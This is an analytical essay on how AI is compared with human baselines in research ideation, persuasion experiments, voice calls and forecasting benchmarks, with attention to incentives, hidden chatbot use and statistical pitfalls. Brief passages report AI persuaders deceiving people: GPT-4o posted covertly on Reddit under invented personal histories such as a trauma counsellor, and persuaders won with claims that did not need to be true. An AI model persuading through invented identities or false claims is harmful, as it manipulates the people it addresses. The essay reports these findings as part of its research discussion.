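Experts sometimes have a reason to hold back that ordinary participants don't. A scientist with an excellent idea may gain more from publishing it than from giving it to someone else's experiment for a fee, so a study that asks experts for ideas may collect the ones they don't plan to publish themselves.

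This concern applies to a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which experts and an AI system proposed research on language models. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, rated its ideas as more novel. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system drew on 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. An expert is unlikely to do that for any fee, so the AI had an advantage in effort, whether or not it also had one in ability.

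Reviewers can only guess whether an untested idea will work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that in early studies AI ideas seemed highly novel but were often less feasible or less grounded than people's. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, therefore had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from experts and 24 from the AI, without telling them where each idea came from. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers then scored the results.

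| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before testing | Human ideas, before testing | AI ideas, after testing | Human ideas, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before testing, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI's scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while the human ideas' scores barely changed except for the overall score.

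There is strong evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, because their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on every measure. The evidence that the human ideas were better is weaker. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas were significantly ahead on most measures. But each project had four or five reviews, which weren't fully independent because the reviewers were seeing the same strengths and faults. When the researchers counted each idea once, none of the differences after testing was significant.

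The researchers who carried out the ideas earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $2,660 each for an average of 103 hours of work. They could also develop the project into a publication of their own. The bonus didn't depend on good results, and this suited the purpose, since a reward for good results might have tempted people to improve a poor idea. Even with the bonus, only 43 of the 66 people who signed up finished. Nearly all of the others left for personal reasons.

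Si and colleagues found that people spent an average of 113 hours carrying out each human idea and 94 carrying out each AI idea, so the AI's ideas may have suffered from less work. However, reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score and judged that both had followed the original ideas about equally closely. The people who carried out the AI's ideas also reported knowing their topics slightly better. The difference in hours is therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall.

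The follow-up also makes it less important whether the experts held back their best ideas. If they did, the human ideas were equally handicapped before and after testing, and the AI still lost its lead. Better human ideas would probably have put the AI further behind. The AI's early lead came from reviewers' expectations of what the ideas would achieve, and a bonus for the experts would not have corrected those expectations.

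### Participants who secretly use chatbots

Pay also affects whether people do the work themselves. People on flat pay can use a chatbot to save time, and people competing for a bonus might use one to improve their chances of winning. In either case, the human baseline would partly measure the AI's performance.

Suppose that a fraction c of the human group secretly copies from an AI that is exactly as good as the one in the study. The lead that researchers observe is then

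(1 − c) × true lead

so the true lead is the observed one divided by 1 − c. Claude's compliance rate was 7.6 points higher than people's. If one persuader in ten had secretly used an equally good AI, its true lead over unaided people would have been 8.5 points. If three in ten had, it would have been 10.9. Secret use of this kind makes the AI's advantage look smaller than it is. If people were really better than the AI, it would hide their advantage in the same way.

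The error is harder to predict when participants use a different chatbot. Someone who copies from a newer model could beat the older one in the study, and the researchers might conclude that people are still ahead. Someone who accepts a bad answer without reading it could do worse than they would have alone. People who edit a chatbot's suggestions may do better than either.

Salvi and colleagues banned AI tools and warned that anyone who used them would be excluded, but still found clear signs of AI use or plagiarism in 20 debates, about 3% of those they ran. This is only a rough estimate of AI use, because it includes plagiarism and misses anyone who hid their chatbot use well. The researchers collected the data between December 2023 and April 2024, and chatbots have become much more common since.

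To find these cases, they read every debate, looking for impossibly fast typing and ChatGPT's standard style, and ran plagiarism-detection software. These checks catch people who paste in a whole answer, but may miss those who retype it slowly or ask the chatbot for a casual tone. Schoenegger and colleagues also banned AI tools, and asked quiz takers at the end whether they had used any. People have little reason to admit it when they might lose their pay, so researchers should ask only after promising that an honest answer won't affect their pay.

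Task design can also limit outside help. Schoenegger and colleagues included forecasts partly because nobody could look up the answers. This limits outside help for quiz takers more than for persuaders, who could still ask a chatbot to write an argument about next week's weather. But the human persuaders' messages averaged seven words and were simple enough for a child of about nine to read, while Claude's text was several school years harder. Widespread copying from chatbots would probably have produced longer and more complicated messages.

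Quiz takers can't reliably tell whether a persuader is using AI. In the quiz study, 91% of people who talked to Claude said their partner was an AI, but so did 51% of those who talked to a person. If ten of every hundred human persuaders secretly used a chatbot, and quiz takers judged them at these rates, they would identify about nine of the ten but also wrongly suspect about 46 of the other 90. Only about one in six of the people they suspected would have used a chatbot.

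Excluding everyone who looks suspicious could do more harm than the cheating. A person who writes quickly, fluently and confidently may seem to be using a chatbot, and may also be one of the best persuaders in the group. Removing such people weakens the human baseline and makes the AI's lead look larger.

Direct evidence of whether participants used AI is safer than judgements of style. Researchers can record keystrokes, block pasting, or have people work in a supervised room, although supervision costs more and limits who can take part. Researchers should also set exclusion rules before seeing the results, as Salvi and colleagues did by announcing their manual review in advance, and report the AI's lead both with and without the people they suspect of using AI.

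## Ordinary people, selected people and professionals

A human score is more likely to reflect people's own best efforts if researchers block chatbots and offer a worthwhile bonus, but it still depends on who those people are. In a headline about AI out-persuading "humans" or "experts", those words could refer to any of four kinds of people.

A typical person is near the middle of the general population, and researchers usually approximate this person with randomly chosen online workers. The best of a large sample are people researchers pick from such a population because they scored well on the task. A trained competitor, such as a tournament debater, has prepared for contests with fixed rules. A working professional does a similar task for a living.

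These groups can't be ranked on a single scale of skill, because their members may have experience with different tasks. For example, a champion debater may never have asked a stranger for money, and an experienced fundraiser may never have argued about tax policy in writing.

### Why one group's average says little about another

An average doesn't show how much the people in a group differ. Suppose an AI system shifts opinion by 8 points, and the average adult in each of two towns shifts it by 5 (all these figures are invented). A study that gave only averages would report the same 3-point lead for the AI in both towns. But if the standard deviation in the first town is 0.7 points, the best 1% of adults there shift opinion by about 6.6 points or more, and the AI beats practically everyone. If the standard deviation in the second town is 3 points, the best 1% shift it by about 12 points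 or more, and about one adult in six beats the AI.

Knowing the full range of ordinary people's performance wouldn't show us how well professionals would do, because training can take people far outside that range. For example, the best of a thousand people who have never flown a plane are a poor guide to how well pilots fly.

A model can match experienced people on average while some of them still outperform it. In the 100 debates reported in *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters, and raters gave it the win 51.2% of the time, roughly a tie. By average score it ranked sixth out of 21, so five of the 20 people did better.

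### Four experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of AI with different kinds of human persuader, in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

The first three experiments were about ten UK policy positions. Before and after each text conversation, participants answered three questions about one position, and the researchers averaged the answers into a rating. Software randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the neutral comparison chat, so the human and AI persuaders talked to similar people on average.

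Conversations had between two and ten alternating turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

The researchers made the human side stronger in several ways, as the table shows. The last two columns are in percentage points.

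| Human group | Pay | Preparation | Practice on the task | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation for results, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice | About 13 conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation for results, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, choice of issues | About 5 conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
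| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | None | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also give the debaters' gap as 6.0 points, measured against AI's effect in the debaters' own experiment. The table uses 4.6, which is measured against AI's effect pooled over the first three experiments, so that every row has the same AI estimate. For the debaters alone, 6.0 is the better figure, because they and the AI were persuading the same pool of people over the same weeks. AI's effect averaged about 13.9 points in the first two experiments and 12.9 over all three, so it was probably lower in the third, where the canvassers took part. The canvassers' gap within their own experiment may therefore have been smaller than 5.9.

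AI outperformed every human group by more than chance would explain. The debaters were clearly better than the random workers. The differences between debaters, tournament winners and canvassers are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, so the table is weak evidence for ranking those three.

### How the tournament winners earned their place

Before the first experiment, 1,154 online workers, representative of the UK population, competed in a three-week, four-round tournament. They held 9,475 conversations with a separate group of 2,634 people. After each round, the researchers estimated how persuasive each contestant had been, and the most persuasive advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

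The contestants averaged about eight conversations each, too few to separate skill from luck with much confidence. Some winners had probably just met people who were easy to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly measured the winners again in new conversations, and the 7.2 points come from those, so lucky results in the tournament don't inflate the figure. But some ordinary persuaders will have got through and some excellent ones will have been eliminated, which makes the group weaker than the true best tenth.

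Selection accounts for at most about half of the winners' 2.5-point advantage over the random workers, by a rough calculation. Pooling their human groups, the researchers estimated that individuals differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The top tenth of a bell-shaped distribution average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so if random workers vary by about that much, even perfect selection would add only about 1.2 points. The winners also had double the hourly pay, a reward for every successful conversation, a few days' notice and about 13 practice conversations. These may explain the rest of the advantage, and chance may have contributed too. Giving a random group the same pay and practice would have separated their effects from that of selection.

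### Professionals at an unfamiliar task

The canvassers had the most real-world experience of any group, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did only about as well as online workers selected through a three-week tournament.

One likely reason is that the task was new to the canvassers. They normally talk to people face to face, where they can use their voice and expression and see how a listener reacts, but here they typed arguments about national policy. They also had less help than the debaters, who had voted on which policy positions everyone would argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and held practice conversations. A forum post titled *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating* suggests that the results show elite debaters are more persuasive than laypeople and canvassers. The results support this for random laypeople, but the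 debaters led the canvassers by only 1.4 points, and preparation could account for that lead.

The experiment supports the claim that AI beats professional canvassers who are given a week's notice to type to strangers about politics. It doesn't show how the same canvassers would compare with AI after a month of practice in text, or when talking to people on a doorstep.

### Whether anyone beat the AI

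A few people could have been better than the AI even if their group's average was lower, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part twice. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

Each random worker held only about eight conversations, so the statistical method behind these estimates pulls individual results towards the group's average. That is sensible when individual results are so noisy, but it also makes a rare, outstanding persuader hard to detect. The researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three of the 318 results were then significantly higher than the AI's at the usual threshold, but the researchers note that chance alone would produce about 16.

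Chance would produce 16 such results if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI, but most were well below it, so chance should produce far fewer. The three may still have been lucky, and finding out would require giving them many more conversations. For now, there is strong evidence that people as good as the AI were rare in these groups, and weaker evidence that there were none.

AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in nearly all of the 49 participant subgroups examined. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. AI led by 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. The average lead therefore depends partly on who is being persuaded.

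### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, 43 of the elite debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, which was their first feedback on results. At any point in an old conversation, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

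The debaters' messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the data are consistent with no improvement. AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The gap measured within each experiment fell from 6.0 points in the first to 4.1 in the second. Only about half of that fall came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest came from a slightly lower estimate of AI's effect in the second experiment. The 4.1 is not comparable with the table's 4.6 because the two figures use different AI estimates.

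Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training does not appear to close the gap. Their result supports this for eight hours of coaching, which is more than human participants get in most studies. The study measured performance only before and after the coaching, so it can't show where improvement would level off. It also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so any gain could have come from extra practice. Still, the debaters had almost nine years of competitive experience on average, a large financial incentive and direct access to their opponent's methods. If a short course could have made them equal to the AI, it should have had a visible effect.

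### AI at human speed

The second experiment also tested what happened when the AI had to write like a person. In the first experiment, elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

The researchers delayed the AI's replies by an average of 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. Length was harder to control than delay, because some models kept writing more than instructed and others less. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using the formula

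next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already complete. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In the end the AI averaged 55 words, against 59 for the coached debaters. The match holds for the average and not for each message.

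Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points, almost the same as its lead over the debaters. Since the researchers imposed the delay and the length limit together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI wins by fitting more information into a conversation. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

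Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants largely couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

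This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that the number of claims is the cause. Nobody randomly assigned that number, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. The number of claims alone doesn't easily explain why the debaters tied with the slowed AI, which made about 12 per conversation. The debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies that they made between four and five after coaching.

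The researchers' analysis treats each doubling of the number of claims as having the same effect. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by roughly 3.6 points, but they tied.

The debaters may have chosen better claims, explained them better or tailored them more closely to the other person's doubts. When the researchers compared people and AI at the same number of claims, with the slowed AI included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive. The interval runs from −0.1 to 3.0, so this is only weak evidence that skilled people are more persuasive per claim.

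### Is volume an ability?

The speed test could mean that AI types faster than a coached debater but argues no better. With roughly equal time and space the two tied, and the debaters used fewer facts. Some of the speed difference also came from the chat software, because the researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared paragraph and edit it in seconds. If debaters had been able to use their own notes, they might have closed part of the gap without arguing any better.

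The other reading is that producing relevant material quickly is part of being persuasive. A fast typist with little to say would gain nothing from writing more. The AI had to find facts relevant to the other person's last message and arrange them into a readable reply. Debating competitions also reward producing many good arguments under time pressure.

The first reading is better for a claim about judgement or rhetorical skill, while the second is better for a charity or campaign that is deciding whether to use AI in text conversations and cares about the effect of the whole conversation. The speed test does not support the idea that AI can argue in a way that would beat a good debater line for line. It also suggests that AI's lead should shrink wherever the medium limits how much either side can say.

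### Raising money for charity

Participants can change a rating without giving up any money, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the firm had collected for between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

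Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI raised them by 21.3%. The difference is 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or nearly 15p per person. More people donated after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts.

The cause suited the canvassers much better than national policy did, so this is the study's best test of professionals. It still left out much of their job, because they couldn't stop passers-by or show warmth in person. Linch argues that Hackenburg and colleagues overstate this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations. The firm's record supports this concern. Its 22,583 donors gave £824,297 of their own money, an average of about £36.50 each, whereas participants in the experiment were deciding what to do with £1 that the researchers had just given them. AI clearly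 did better in the experiment, but that isn't enough reason to expect it to triple a real campaign's income.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuasive effect (points) | Straight after | At follow-up | Interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
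| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk by about three-quarters. AI's effect had fallen to 14% of its original size and the human effect to 5%, though the human figure is so uncertain that the true percentages could be equal. The lasting effects are evidence against the suspicion that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since effects due to politeness would be unlikely to last for months.

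About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 points more than those who had talked to canvassers, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

How large a lead to quote depends on when people will act on what they heard. The immediate effect is the relevant figure for a charity that asks for a donation at the end of a conversation. A campaign that talks to voters in spring about an autumn election should expect something closer to the follow-up figure, unless it talks to them again. The experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

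### Paid listeners and real audiences

Participants had agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour, so every persuader started with someone willing to listen. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026) calls the experimental setting "easy-mode persuasion" in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and points to a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people contacted.

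These figures show that multiplying the persuasive effect per conversation by the number of voters on a list doesn't give a campaign's total effect. They don't show that AI is worse than people, because Tadepalli gives no reply rate for human texters in the same campaign, and voters may ignore both equally. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted, but advertisements aren't conversations, and polls can be wrong for many other reasons.

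The experiments could still favour the AI because they supplied listeners to both sides, and winning a stranger's attention is a large part of a canvasser's skill. Having to reach people also narrows AI's cost advantage. Simon cites research by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the hourly costs of a chatbot and a canvasser would suggest.

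Linch recounts that researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The users it persuaded had asked for counterarguments but, unlike participants in a paid survey, weren't paid to listen. However, the AI invented personal histories, such as that of a trauma counsellor, which gave it an advantage over honest human users.

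Linch judges that AI is more persuasive overall than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional, giving more weight to AI's limited real-world effects than to experiments. This is consistent with AI's lead over canvassers, because Linch also counts building relationships and influencing whole populations as persuasion. A system can outperform professionals in a 14-minute text chat but be worse at most of what professional persuaders do.

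Two other limits concern the persuaders. All of them were strangers to the participants, and a doctor or a friend might do far better with the same words. In the policy experiments, the AI used only the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study. Other instructions might have made it more persuasive, in which case the results understate what AI can do. The strategy also gave the AI an advantage, because researchers had already tested it on thousands of people and the debaters learned about it only when they received coaching.

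### Tests by voice

Spoken conversation would be a good test of whether AI's lead depends on how many words it produces. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, while people usually speak at about 150. The AI would gain nothing similar, because listeners can't take in speech much faster than that, and one of its 294-word messages would take about two minutes to read aloud. If word count explains most of AI's advantage, the lead should be much smaller by phone.

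As of early December 2026, no published test seems to have compared current AI with human experts at changing political opinions by voice or in person. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes the largest recent voice experiment, in which AI callers discussed defence spending or aid to the poor with about 4,300 US adults. The experiment compared male-sounding and female-sounding AI voices and found no meaningful difference overall, but it had no human callers. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI persuader using audio was more persuasive than a neutral conversation, but the test had only 24 participants and no human persuaders.

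Older studies of phone calls do compare AI with professionals, and the professionals did better. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to collect overdue debts. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the value of repayments was lower in the AI group by 12% of the overdue amount. Some of that gap arose because the human callers called more often. But on the first call they answered, borrowers were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

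This is a strong human baseline because the callers were doing their usual job in their usual medium, and their pay depended on what they collected. But the AI belonged to an earlier generation, with its largest improvement in 2021, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) tested a newer system, built on a language model, against human sales agents. The system came close to the agents on the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuasion and at answering objections. Reviewers scored the calls on 22 criteria, which is a less direct measure than counting sales.

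The debt study also raises the possibility that people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, which faster or better speech wouldn't change. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer evidence that labelling written messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. Both findings could be right, because reading an argument is different from making a promise. A phone test with current AI, professional canvassers and randomly assigned listeners should therefore also randomize whether listeners know if the caller is AI or human.

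## Individuals, teams and crowds in forecasting

In the persuasion experiments, each listener talked to a single persuader, so a strong debater could not make up for a weak one. In forecasting, by contrast, anyone can combine several people's probabilities into one, which lets their errors offset each other. This is how the AI system in the earlier Brier score example could beat three people's average score but lose to their combined forecast.

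### Why a group beats its average member

In that example, the three people gave 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that happened. Their average score was 0.22, but their mean forecast, 60%, scored 0.16. The difference of 0.06 comes entirely from their disagreement. For any yes-or-no question,

average score of the members = score of their mean forecast + variance of their forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which here is (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) / 3, or 0.06. A variance is never negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. If all three people had said 60%, combining their forecasts would not have improved the score.

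ForecastBench and Metaculus use the median forecast for yes-or-no questions, because one extreme forecast can't move it far. However, the median can score worse than the forecasters do on average. If three people forecast 90%, 30% and 30% for an event that then happens, the median gets a Brier score of 0.49, while the three people average 0.33 (lower is better).

A group that talks can do better than the mean or median of its members' forecasts. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each finds evidence that raises the probability to 70%. If they found separate pieces of evidence, someone who knew both would say about 84%. If they read the same article, 70% is still right. The mean and median are 70% in both cases, but the forecasters could find out by talking whether they relied on the same evidence.

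Extra members help less when everyone makes the same mistakes. If all forecasters' errors have the same variance and any two errors have correlation r, the mean of n forecasts has an error variance of

r + (1 − r) / n

times that of one forecaster. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.37. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.82, so the other nine add little. Repeated runs of one language model share the same training and often the same sources, so they are probably closer to the second case than ten people with different backgrounds would be.

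### One AI or several

Suppose an AI system answers the same question three times and gives 65%, 60% and 55%. Its mean forecast is 60%, the same as the three people's, but its answers are much closer together. A single run scores 0.162 on average, and the combined forecast scores 0.160.

| | Against the average person (0.220) | Against the three people combined (0.160) |
|---|---|---|
| One AI run, on average (0.162) | AI ahead by 0.058 | AI behind by 0.002 |
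| Three AI runs combined (0.160) | AI ahead by 0.060 | Tie |

The AI's large lead in the middle column shows that it is more consistent than the people are with each other. It doesn't show that the AI would add anything for someone who could ask all three people.

Current contests differ in who competes on each side. Metaculus calls an AI forecasting system a "bot" and hosts an open competition called the Metaculus Cup.

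| Contest | AI side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, October 2025 | One model | Median of superforecasters who worked mostly alone |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | A system that combines several models | The same median |
| Metaculus team contests | Ten leading bots, combined | Ten Pros, who could confer, combined |
| Metaculus Cup | Single bots | Whoever enters |

Comparing one model run with one person suits a claim about individual forecasting ability. A comparison of each side at its best should allow any method of combining model runs or people. For a buyer, the relevant choice may be between eight model runs for a few dollars and a panel of experts for thousands. Comparing an AI ensemble with the average individual fits none of these purposes well and usually favors the AI.

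Eight runs of one model bring less variety than eight people, so matching the number of runs to the number of people doesn't make a contest fair. Researchers can instead report how each side's score changes as they add runs or people. If the AI stops improving after four runs but the human panel is still improving at sixteen members, readers will know that a small panel was a weak baseline.

### How ForecastBench links 2024 to 2026

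ForecastBench sends AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series. One asked whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher in a year's time. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

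The superforecasters have taken part only once, on 21 July 2024. Dominus (2026) counts 39 of them in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public data. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had answers, as did 521 dataset questions. The overall score weights the two types equally, so each answered market question counts about nine times as much as an answered dataset question.

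Current AI systems and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions, and a raw Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. ForecastBench therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's own probability. If the market gives 80% to something that happens, the market's Brier score is 0.04. A forecaster who gives 90% scores 0.01, or −0.03 after the adjustment. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

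Most dataset questions have no market price. For these, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together, using forecasters who took part in more than one round to link the rounds. Suppose superforecasters beat an older AI model by 0.02 on the same questions in 2024, and a new system beats that AI model by 0.03 on different questions in 2026. The estimate would then put the new system 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters.

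This works only if the old model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. Its knowledge gets older every month, so its forecasts may get worse. The 2026 questions would then look harder than they are, and the new system would get too much credit. ForecastBench limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. Comparing 2026 with 2024 then requires a chain of several models, and each link adds some error.

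Some evidence suggests that the adjustment works. In simulations by the benchmark's team, which Dominus reports, rankings by the adjusted score had a 0.91 correlation with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters' market questions happened to be ones where the market is easier to beat. Correcting for this moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, which is too little to matter. The check doesn't cover the dataset questions, where the comparison depends on the chain.

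Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. In March 2026 the benchmark switched to a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. It fell because the scale depends on the difficulty of all the questions so far, and harder ones had been added. Comparing their April score with the best AI system's August score of 76.6 would suggest that people were still ahead, but on the August scale the AI led by one point.

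### From a gap of 0.020 to likely parity

In October 2025 the best AI model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101. The superforecasters had 0.081. Bastani and colleagues put this gap in context by starting from the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The superforecasters had gone 68% of the way from there to a perfect score, and GPT-4.5 had gone 60%. The best scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which pointed to parity in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. (GPT-4.5 owed part of its score to copying the market prices in its instructions.)

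By January 2026 the gap was 0.017, and two systems from outside teams shared second place behind the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that one, from xAI, had the Grok model search for information, produce eight forecasts and average them. The other, from the company Cassi, combined forecasts from two OpenAI models and had another model review the reasoning. As the gap narrowed, the AI side changed from single models to groups, while the human side stayed the same. Some of the AI's progress may therefore come from combining forecasts, though we can't tell how much from the scores.

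AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched them overall, and that Cassi's system was the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgement about one-off events.

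Cassi's overall score had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the direction tested, 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are all too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they are not evidence for it.

The institute's own caveats fit this reading. It warned that results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also described the superforecaster median as a reference point that AI may later exceed.

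As of early December 2026, the institute doesn't seem to have published results from the new superforecaster round it planned for the autumn. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and still cited the July post as evidence.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the research project of the same name, sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and charities. It would lose business if customers thought AI forecasts were just as good, so its general verdicts warrant caution. Its description of the ForecastBench study is more reliable, because the Forecasting Research Institute and the public data confirm the most important parts.

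Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024. People's judgement probably changes little in two years, but their tools have changed a great deal. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved the accuracy of participants' forecasts by 24% to 28%. Superforecasters now have much better assistants. A new round that allowed AI help would therefore produce a stronger baseline, but it would no longer measure people alone.

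The old baseline is also small. On market questions, the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. That interval is 0.034 wide, more than the gap of 0.020 between people and the best AI overall in October 2025. The interval can narrow only as the last of the 2024 questions resolve or when superforecasters answer new ones, not through testing more AI systems.

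Good Judgment's strongest objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone. It cites randomised trials from the original Good Judgment Project, in which teams consistently beat individuals. Taking a median cancels out some individual errors, but it doesn't let forecasters share evidence. Cassi's system searches for evidence and then has a model weigh several lines of reasoning, which is closer to what a team does. The 2024 baseline is probably too weak for comparing how well each side can forecast at its best.

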